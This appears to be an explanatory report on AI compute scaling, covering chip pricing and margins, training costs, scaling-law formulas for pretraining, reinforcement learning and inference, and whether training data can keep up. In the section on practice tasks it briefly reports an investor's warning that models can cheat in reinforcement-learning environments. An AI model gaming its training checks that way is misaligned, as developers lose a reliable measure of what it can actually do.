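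Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia probably lowers this margin by selling most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, which Epoch AI thinks earn less per dollar of sales. Nvidia also has to pay for research and software out of its gross margin, so not all of it is profit.

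With margins this large, price-performance depends on Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering. If Nvidia halved the price of a $35,000 chip, performance per dollar would double without any change to the chip. That equals 1.7 years of progress at 49% a year.

Something like this may already have happened on a smaller scale. The investment firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000, according to TechRadar. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, nine times what it cost to make, while a B200 sells for $35,000, five to six times its cost. If these rough estimates are right, part of the gain from Blackwell came from a smaller markup.

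### More money or better value

If the total computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much computing power as the year before, spending must grow by 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or about 1.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, better value then accounts for 44% of the growth and higher spending for 56%.

This calculation mixes two periods, since the price study ends in 2025 and the sales trend continues into 2026. Using only the price study's data avoids this problem. Its quarterly figures add up to spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

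| Change | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing bought | Share from better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0× | 2.35× | 11.8× | 35% |

In 2024, AI computing grew mostly because companies bought more of the same chips. In 2025, Blackwell chips contributed more to the growth than increased spending did. The share of growth attributed to better chips is much higher in periods when a new generation arrives, so the two-year figure of 35% is a fairer estimate than the figure for either year alone.

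In 2026 spending may again have accounted for a larger share of the growth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was 2.1 times its level a year earlier, according to Xinhua. That figure includes networking equipment and is not adjusted for inflation, but it suggests that spending is growing faster than the 1.7× in the first calculation. Some buyers' spending is growing much faster still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

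New computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before the Rubin generation of chips, for which Nvidia had recorded no sales by July 2026.

### The cost of training runs

The estimated cost of a training run depends on how one accounts for chips that remain useful afterwards. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated each run's cost as the value its hardware lost during training, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, while buying the hardware would have cost $800 million.

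Across 45 frontier models released up to the end of 2023, the cost per training run grew 2.4× a year (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×). The trend is more reliable than the individual cost estimates, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four. Using cloud rental prices instead doubled the average estimate but gave almost the same growth rate, 2.6× a year.

Chips made up only 44% of the hardware and energy costs, with much of the rest going on servers and networking. When chip prices fall, the cost of a training run therefore falls by a smaller percentage. Staff are another large expense. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, pay and equity made up 29–49% of the cost of development, including experiments.

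Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. It estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, so developers get about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. This improvement accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute, close to the 21% to 27% that comes from higher speed per chip.

### If only the chips had improved

If developers had kept the number of chips and the length of training runs at their 2018 levels, the 1.41× annual growth in chip speed would have made the largest runs about eight times bigger by 2024. At the measured rate of 4.17× a year, they grew about 5,000-fold. Similarly, if buyers had held their spending at the 2023 level, they would have bought 2.35 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2023, instead of almost 12 times.

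Better chips also made it practical to build larger clusters, an effect these comparisons leave out because they treat the factors as independent. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips that drew 13 megawatts. Matching Colossus with V100s would take about 1.6 million of them and, at Summit's power use per chip, roughly 750 megawatts. Colossus needed an eighth as many chips and about 300 megawatts. Without better hardware, companies might have spent less on larger clusters.

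## How does more computing make a model more capable?

Developers can use extra computing for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference. In pretraining, it lets them train a larger model on more text, which makes the model better at predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning, it allows more attempts at practice tasks, and at inference it allows longer reasoning or more tries at each question. All three raise scores, with diminishing returns. The gains from pretraining are the most predictable, as long as one measures prediction loss and not the score on a particular task.

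### A formula for pretraining loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and proposed this formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

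E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be certain which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the results of real runs.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, because each token requires two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

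With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles N has to halve D. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of αA/N<sup>α</sup>, while the matching cut in D raises it by about 1% of βB/D<sup>β</sup>. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)<sup>a</sup> and D = (1/G)(C/6)<sup>1−a</sup>, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)<sup>1/(α+β)</sup>

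The exponents α and β describe how quickly a model's loss falls as its parameters and training tokens increase. If they are about equal, the best number of parameters grows as computing to the power *a*, where *a* is about a half, so a developer with four times the computing budget should double both the parameters and the tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These constants give *a* = 0.513 and G = 0.120, and the following results:

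| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.110 | 0.105 | 2.032 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 312 billion | 5.34 trillion | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.912 |

The first tenfold increase in computing reduces the total loss by only 3.6%, and the second by 2.4%. These reductions are small because most of the total is E, which no amount of computing removes. The rest falls by a third with each tenfold increase. Halving it takes about 49 times as much computing, or roughly two and a half years of growth at 5× a year.

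These falls in loss also look small when converted to probabilities. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.1% to 14.1% and then to 14.8%.

The split between size and text has a small effect on loss. Starting from the first row of the table, a developer who put the whole tenfold increase into parameters would reach a loss of 1.971, and one who put it all into text would reach 1.972. Both are close to the best possible 1.960, but the waste grows if developers repeat such a one-sided split over several generations of models.

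### How the advice changed

Between 2020 and 2022, developers tended to train very large models on relatively little text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had shown that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and computing, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a tenfold increase in the computing budget, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

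Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training software usually lowers this rate during a run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length and measured losses partway through. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than the ones Hoffmann's team trained.

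To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computing as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. With the constants above, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A training run that split its computing well between model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with half the computing.

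Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of computing between model size and training data in three ways. Two agreed with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70 with the constants originally published. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit by reconstructing 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. Their refitted formula gave about 20.

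One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The software had also produced an implausibly narrow range for *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise and found a range more than forty times as wide, with a central estimate of 0.50. The corrected estimate therefore still supports the advice to increase size and text together.

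### Why developers now depart from it

The formula finds the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, so smaller models need less. Developers therefore train small models on far more text than the formula's optimum, a practice called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of training tokens per parameter: about 1.7 for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla, 143 for the smallest of Meta's first Llama models and 1,875 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

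That Llama 3 model took about 7.2×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. According to the formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with 1.3×10<sup>23</sup>. But the smaller Llama model uses about 5×10<sup>10</sup> fewer FLOP for every token it processes, so after about 11 trillion tokens it has saved as much computing as its extra training used. Ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would use that many in under four months. This estimate is rough because Llama 3 trained on different text, and on thirty times as many tokens as any of the models used to fit the formula. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes the computing needed for inference in the choice of model size.

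Mixture-of-experts models are another way to reduce the computation per token. For these models, the N in 6ND counts only the parameters active for each token, and the total can be much larger. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends Hoffmann's formula with terms for sparsity, roughly the share of the model that stays idle. At each of five budgets, the best sparser models had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss.

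*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that how much computing a mixture-of-experts model saves over an ordinary model depends mainly on the share of its parameters that are active for each token, and that the saving grows with the amount of computing used in training. The inactive parameters still take up memory, so a model that needs less arithmetic may need more chips to store it.

### Reinforcement learning

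Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model writes 16 solutions to a maths problem and software checks the answers, scoring each right solution 1 and each wrong one 0. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every solution is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Returns diminish partly because, as the model improves, it solves more of its practice problems on every attempt.

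Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured these returns in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They mostly trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems, setting aside 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times. Its average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

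score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>s</sup>)

C is the computing used so far, C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best method, ScaleRL, *s* was about 2. At that steepness, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C<sub>mid</sub> and 94% at four times C<sub>mid</sub>, so more computing after that adds very little.

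The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. The ceiling on performance depended on the method, so more computing could not make up for a poor method. For example, the ceiling for an early version of the method rose from 52% to 61% when the team used 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

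Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model after using a sixth as much computing for reinforcement learning.

These forecasts are less ambitious than those for pretraining. Most predicted results at twice the computing covered by the fit, and none went beyond about three times. The test problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, though scores also rose on AIME, a difficult school maths competition.

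*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time computing doubles. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly. In maths, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computing used in those results, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

The two formulas can agree closely in the middle of a run and still predict very different scores at higher compute. An S-curve with a steepness of 2 reaches 20% of the possible gain at half of C<sub>mid</sub> and 80% at twice C<sub>mid</sub>. On a logarithmic compute scale, a straight line through those points reaches 110% at four times C<sub>mid</sub>, where the S-curve reaches 94%. A run that stops before its scores flatten therefore cannot show where the ceiling is.

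Reinforcement learning at first used a small part of the total computing. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on this stage for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% as much computing as it used for pretraining. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning computing more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

### Inference

A trained model can also use more computing on each question. It can write out intermediate steps, so that later tokens build on earlier ones, or it can try the question several times.

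*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured how repeated attempts affect success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any of *k* attempts passed its tests. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of *k*, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. A formula fitted to smaller models and up to 32 attempts predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

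Suppose, for example, that such a curve halves the negative logarithm of the success rate with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A model that solves 30% of problems in one attempt would then solve 55% in ten, 74% in a hundred and 86% in a thousand. If the model has eight billion parameters and writes 500 tokens per attempt, the computing per problem rises from 8×10<sup>12</sup> FLOP for one attempt to 8×10<sup>15</sup> for a thousand. Going from a hundred attempts to a thousand accounts for 90% of that computing and raises the success rate by 12 percentage points.

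These gains also depend on being able to recognise a correct answer. This is easy for a program with good tests, but a thousand drafts of a legal opinion are of little use if nobody can tell which is best.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots the accuracy of reasoning models against the FLOP they use per question. Each time the computing is multiplied by a given factor, accuracy rises by a similar amount, until it levels off at a point that depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it levels off below 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is what a model with 100 billion active parameters uses to generate 50,000 tokens. The curve for AIME, a high-school maths competition, is steeper. Each point on these curves is a different model, so the curves mix the effect of longer reasoning with that of larger or better models.

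*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found similarly uneven results for frontier models, with large gains from bigger token budgets on some benchmarks and much smaller ones on others. Newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks, and solve them more reliably, while their token efficiency had not improved much. More inference computing therefore adds to the gains from better training but does not fully replace it.

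Letting a model make repeated attempts at a problem can also change which model is worth training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds repeated attempts to Hoffmann's formula and holds the inference budget fixed. Ten attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model use about as much computing as 87 by an eight-billion-parameter model. When repeated attempts are included, the best choice shifts towards smaller models trained on more text.

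### From loss to task scores

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and a particular task may depend on only a few of them. A model's loss could fall because it got better at predicting French novels, for instance, without any improvement in chemistry.

Even when the relevant predictions improve, the test score may not rise smoothly. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of calculations. At 95% per step it succeeds on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets no credit for a question until it gives the right option the highest probability.

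*About Delphi* describes a set of models from Marin, an open research project. Models trained with less than about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP stayed near chance on accuracy and similar scores, even while their underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then uses results from other models to convert them into scores.

Attempts to predict scores in this way have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

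The text used to measure the loss also mattered. The researchers used one reading-comprehension test to compare models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the models. A yes-or-no test called BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models, but their losses were too similar to reveal one. A trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses.

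Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks directly from training compute, without using the loss. After adjusting for guessing, they used this formula:

−log(accuracy) = A/C<sup>α</sup>

The formula can produce the S-shaped curves that many benchmarks show. The team fitted it to runs of up to 6×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its forecasts were off by two percentage points on average, with errors ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 points on GSM8K. However, the team excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, which is where sudden jumps begin. It also kept the mix of training text the same for these forecasts.

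*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a research review, reports that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size and design, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers who keep the data fixed can therefore often predict a larger model's scores on tests that their smaller models have started to pass. Predicting when a model will first manage a task is much harder, because failed attempts may all score zero.

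Loss does not measure success at tasks, but it can still be a useful guide to general ability. Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss of OpenAI's models on unseen code has tracked their perceived real-world performance surprisingly well.

### Predicting beyond the data

Forecasts of loss can be accurate for training runs much larger than those used to make them. Before training its largest Delphi model, Marin published a forecast of the final loss based on smaller models. The run used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 300 times as much computing as the forecast required, and its loss came within 0.2% of the prediction. The model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, close to the split in the first row of the table above.

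But a close fit does not guarantee a good forecast, because a steep curve with a higher floor can look almost the same as a shallow curve with a lower one. The constants in the worked example put the floor, E, at 1.8172. A second curve with a floor of 1.75 can stay within about 0.005 of the first between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The first curve reaches a loss of 1.912 at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while the second reaches the same loss with less than a third of that compute.

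Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including Delphi and the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They ran the standard fitting procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest computing budget in each set, the estimates from these alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach a given loss.

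Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better software would narrow the spread but not always remove it. On artificial data, two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible still disagreed by a factor of 75. Marin's success shows that a forecast over such a distance can be right, but given these results, the smaller runs alone may not be enough to tell whether it is.

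A fitted law also applies only to the training method and data used to fit it. If a developer changes the model's design or improves the training text, the constants change. The formula assumes new text throughout, so it does not cover a developer who runs out and has to repeat some.

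## Can the supply of data keep up with the chips?

The scaling-law formula implies that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of computing. If so, computing that grows 5× a year requires about 2.2× as much text each year, or 56× as much after five years. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

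A shortage of text would make extra chips less useful for pretraining. The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run in the earlier worked example uses 5.34 trillion tokens. If the developer can find no more text, a larger model can reduce only the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, which is about half of what more computing can remove. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss no more than about 50 times the computing would with enough new text.

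### The stock of public text

The best-known forecast of when text will run out is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). In their 2024 revision, they started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for uncertainty in each of these figures, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

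Much of this text is junk. The team assumed that developers could use 10–40% of web text after removing duplicates, and that training on the same text several times would multiply the effective amount by up to five. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

For the demand side, they assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

D = √(20C/6)

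At 5×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens. They expected developers to reach this point in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers overtrained their models with five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, and with a hundred times as many it would run out in 2025.

The original 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that about half of good training text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. The forecast failed because far more text turned out to be usable than it assumed. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than such a mix, and that training models on the same text more than once could be useful.

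It is not yet clear whether the revised forecast will hold. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest pretraining runs of 2025 at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the formula gives 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Growth of 5× a year would then reach 5×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2028, as forecast. But pretraining may be growing more slowly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which requires at most 18 trillion tokens without overtraining. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check how close they are to the limit.

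Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. But adding both to the training data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would violate people's privacy.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from the web by choosing pages more carefully. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment on how much this has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset, then trained models with combinations of the two. They used five computing budgets, from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

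| | Model recipe | Text collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenWebText |
| 2025 | OLMo-2 | UltraFineWeb |
| Gain in compute efficiency | 3.7× | 12.0× |
| Gain per year | 1.24× | 1.51× |

OpenWebText, released in 2019, holds about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. A developer using OpenWebText needed 12 times as much computing as one using UltraFineWeb to reach the same score.

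Comparing the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025 gives a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is less than the 44× that would come from multiplying the separate gains from recipe and text. The researchers found that the two improvements added to test scores almost independently, but gains that add up in test scores need not multiply as savings in computing.

The choice of test also affects the results. The Pile, a collection rich in research papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English prose. The collections would probably have ranked differently on a programming test. The results also depend on which recipe and collection represent each year, and on how well the researchers tuned each recipe.

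The researchers themselves doubt that better text matters as much for larger models. Bad text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn almost anything that might be useful. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a frontier developer would have to train on it dozens of times.

They also think their figures undervalue model research, because its main contribution was to make large amounts of computing usable. As models and clusters grew, training runs became unstable, ran out of memory or became very slow, and new designs fixed these problems. The problems hardly arise in a run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which uses one ten-millionth as much computing as a run of 10<sup>26</sup>.

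Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered web text than on filtered text. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Some of these models even improved when the team added documents whose words were in random order.

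With larger samples, it took more computing before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the team estimated that this would happen near 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, about 2,000 times the computing used in the largest runs of 2025. If the largest runs grew 5× a year, they would reach that level around 2030, so filtering still helps for now. But the best filter should become looser as computing grows. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise found that training once on unfiltered text worked better than repeating a strictly filtered selection, and that something in between is probably better than either.

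### Repeating text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. The team fitted this formula:

effective text = U + 15U(1 − e<sup>−R/15</sup>)

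U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

The 2023 formula overestimates the value of repeated data because it assumes that repetition never does harm. With enough repetition, a model starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They tested both formulas with 500 million tokens and 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Following the 2023 formula, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven passes over the data, and it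 reached a perplexity of 19.3. Following the new formula, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, and it reached a better perplexity of 17.7.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text. A token read for the second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models can therefore repeat their text more often.

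But if the amount of unique text stays fixed while models grow, the best number of passes over it falls. It was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and four for one with two billion. Frontier developers would be in this position if they ran out of new text. Many of them also use mixture-of-experts designs, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that these overfit repeated text faster than ordinary models.

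Better training methods can reduce the harm from repeating data. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computing. The best loss they reached with standard methods was 3.75. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimate to 3.17, which standard methods could match only with 5.17 times as much text.

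That figure is for infinitely many models of infinite size. A real group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as standard methods given 3.75 times as much text. Computing can replace text in this way, but it takes a lot of computing. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's usual settings imply, training the five took about 1.3×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A single run on the same 200 million tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or about 11,000 times less.

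The finished model doesn't have to be large, however. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by a group of eight such models, and the single model kept 83% of the group's advantage. The approach also worked on mathematical text, where good material is scarcer. Eight models, each trained on four billion tokens of it, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests when combined, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens in the ordinary way scored 39.2%.

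### Rewriting text

A language model can rewrite web pages as tutorials, question-and-answer lists or encyclopedia articles. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to three billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style chapters written from scratch did notably worse.

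Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it in models trained on rewritten text, but saw some signs in models trained on generated textbooks. They tested only one round of training, while the theory is mainly about successive generations of models, each trained on the output of the last.

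These experiments treat the rewriting as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included its cost. A rewriter with N<sub>r</sub> parameters uses about 2N<sub>r</sub> FLOP per token to read the original and another 2N<sub>r</sub> to write the new version. The total for training a model of N parameters on D tokens, a share R of them rewritten, is

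C = 6ND + 4N<sub>r</sub>RD

The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to 32% at 10<sup>22</sup>. At the larger budget, the team trained a 22-billion-parameter model on text from a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter. By the formula, the rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. The larger model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, despite using about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so the rewriter's ability did not limit the larger model's.

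A small rewriter can contain knowledge that is missing from the new model's text, so this result might partly reflect that extra knowledge. The team therefore ran a second experiment with only five billion tokens of web text, in which each rewriter was the same size as the final model and had trained on that same text. The only outside data was seven million tokens of examples from a stronger model. Using rewrites still beat the best result from repetition at every size up to three billion parameters. For the largest model and budget, the best share was 71%, which means the rewriting took about a third of the computing.

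Rewriting text on a larger scale would still take little compute compared with pretraining. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters larger than about eight billion parameters did not necessarily produce better text. A model of that size would need 3.2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to rewrite 100 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs of 2025. The share of chip time would be higher, because memory often limits a chip's speed when a model generates text. However, none of these experiments comes near that scale, and the advantage of synthetic text in Kang and colleagues' study tended to shrink as models grew.

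### Practice tasks and paid experts

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the results, and the model generates the rest of its training data. Suppose an eight-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts and training on them takes about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If the problem is 100 tokens long, that is about 2,000 times the computing needed to pretrain on it once.

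A model learns nothing from a problem it solves every time, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in capability to more computing for reinforcement learning.

The tasks come in "environments", such as a copy of a company's software with a set of jobs to do and programs that check the work. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Brian Zhan warns that models can find ways to cheat in environments that people have built. He prefers rewards from physical experiments, which are harder to cheat but much slower than a program that checks code.

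People can also write training text for pay, but not in the quantities pretraining needs. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year in wages and produce 70 trillion words, or about 88 trillion tokens, which is less than Common Crawl already holds.

Experts are more useful for supplying small amounts of material that the web lacks. If 1,000 specialists each wrote 2,000 words a day for 250 days, they would produce about 600 million tokens, or two millionths of the estimated stock of public text. Unlike the other methods, expert writing doesn't use chips to produce data, and training on it would take almost no computing. Public experiments provide little evidence of how much such material improves a frontier model. The 2019–2025 comparison suggests inferring its value from how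 much laboratories pay for it.

### Will data hold back scaling?

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data "the true limiting factor" because web text grows roughly linearly while computing grows exponentially. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes a similar view held by Elon Musk, who has said that AI has used up all human data, and by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who speaks of "peak data".

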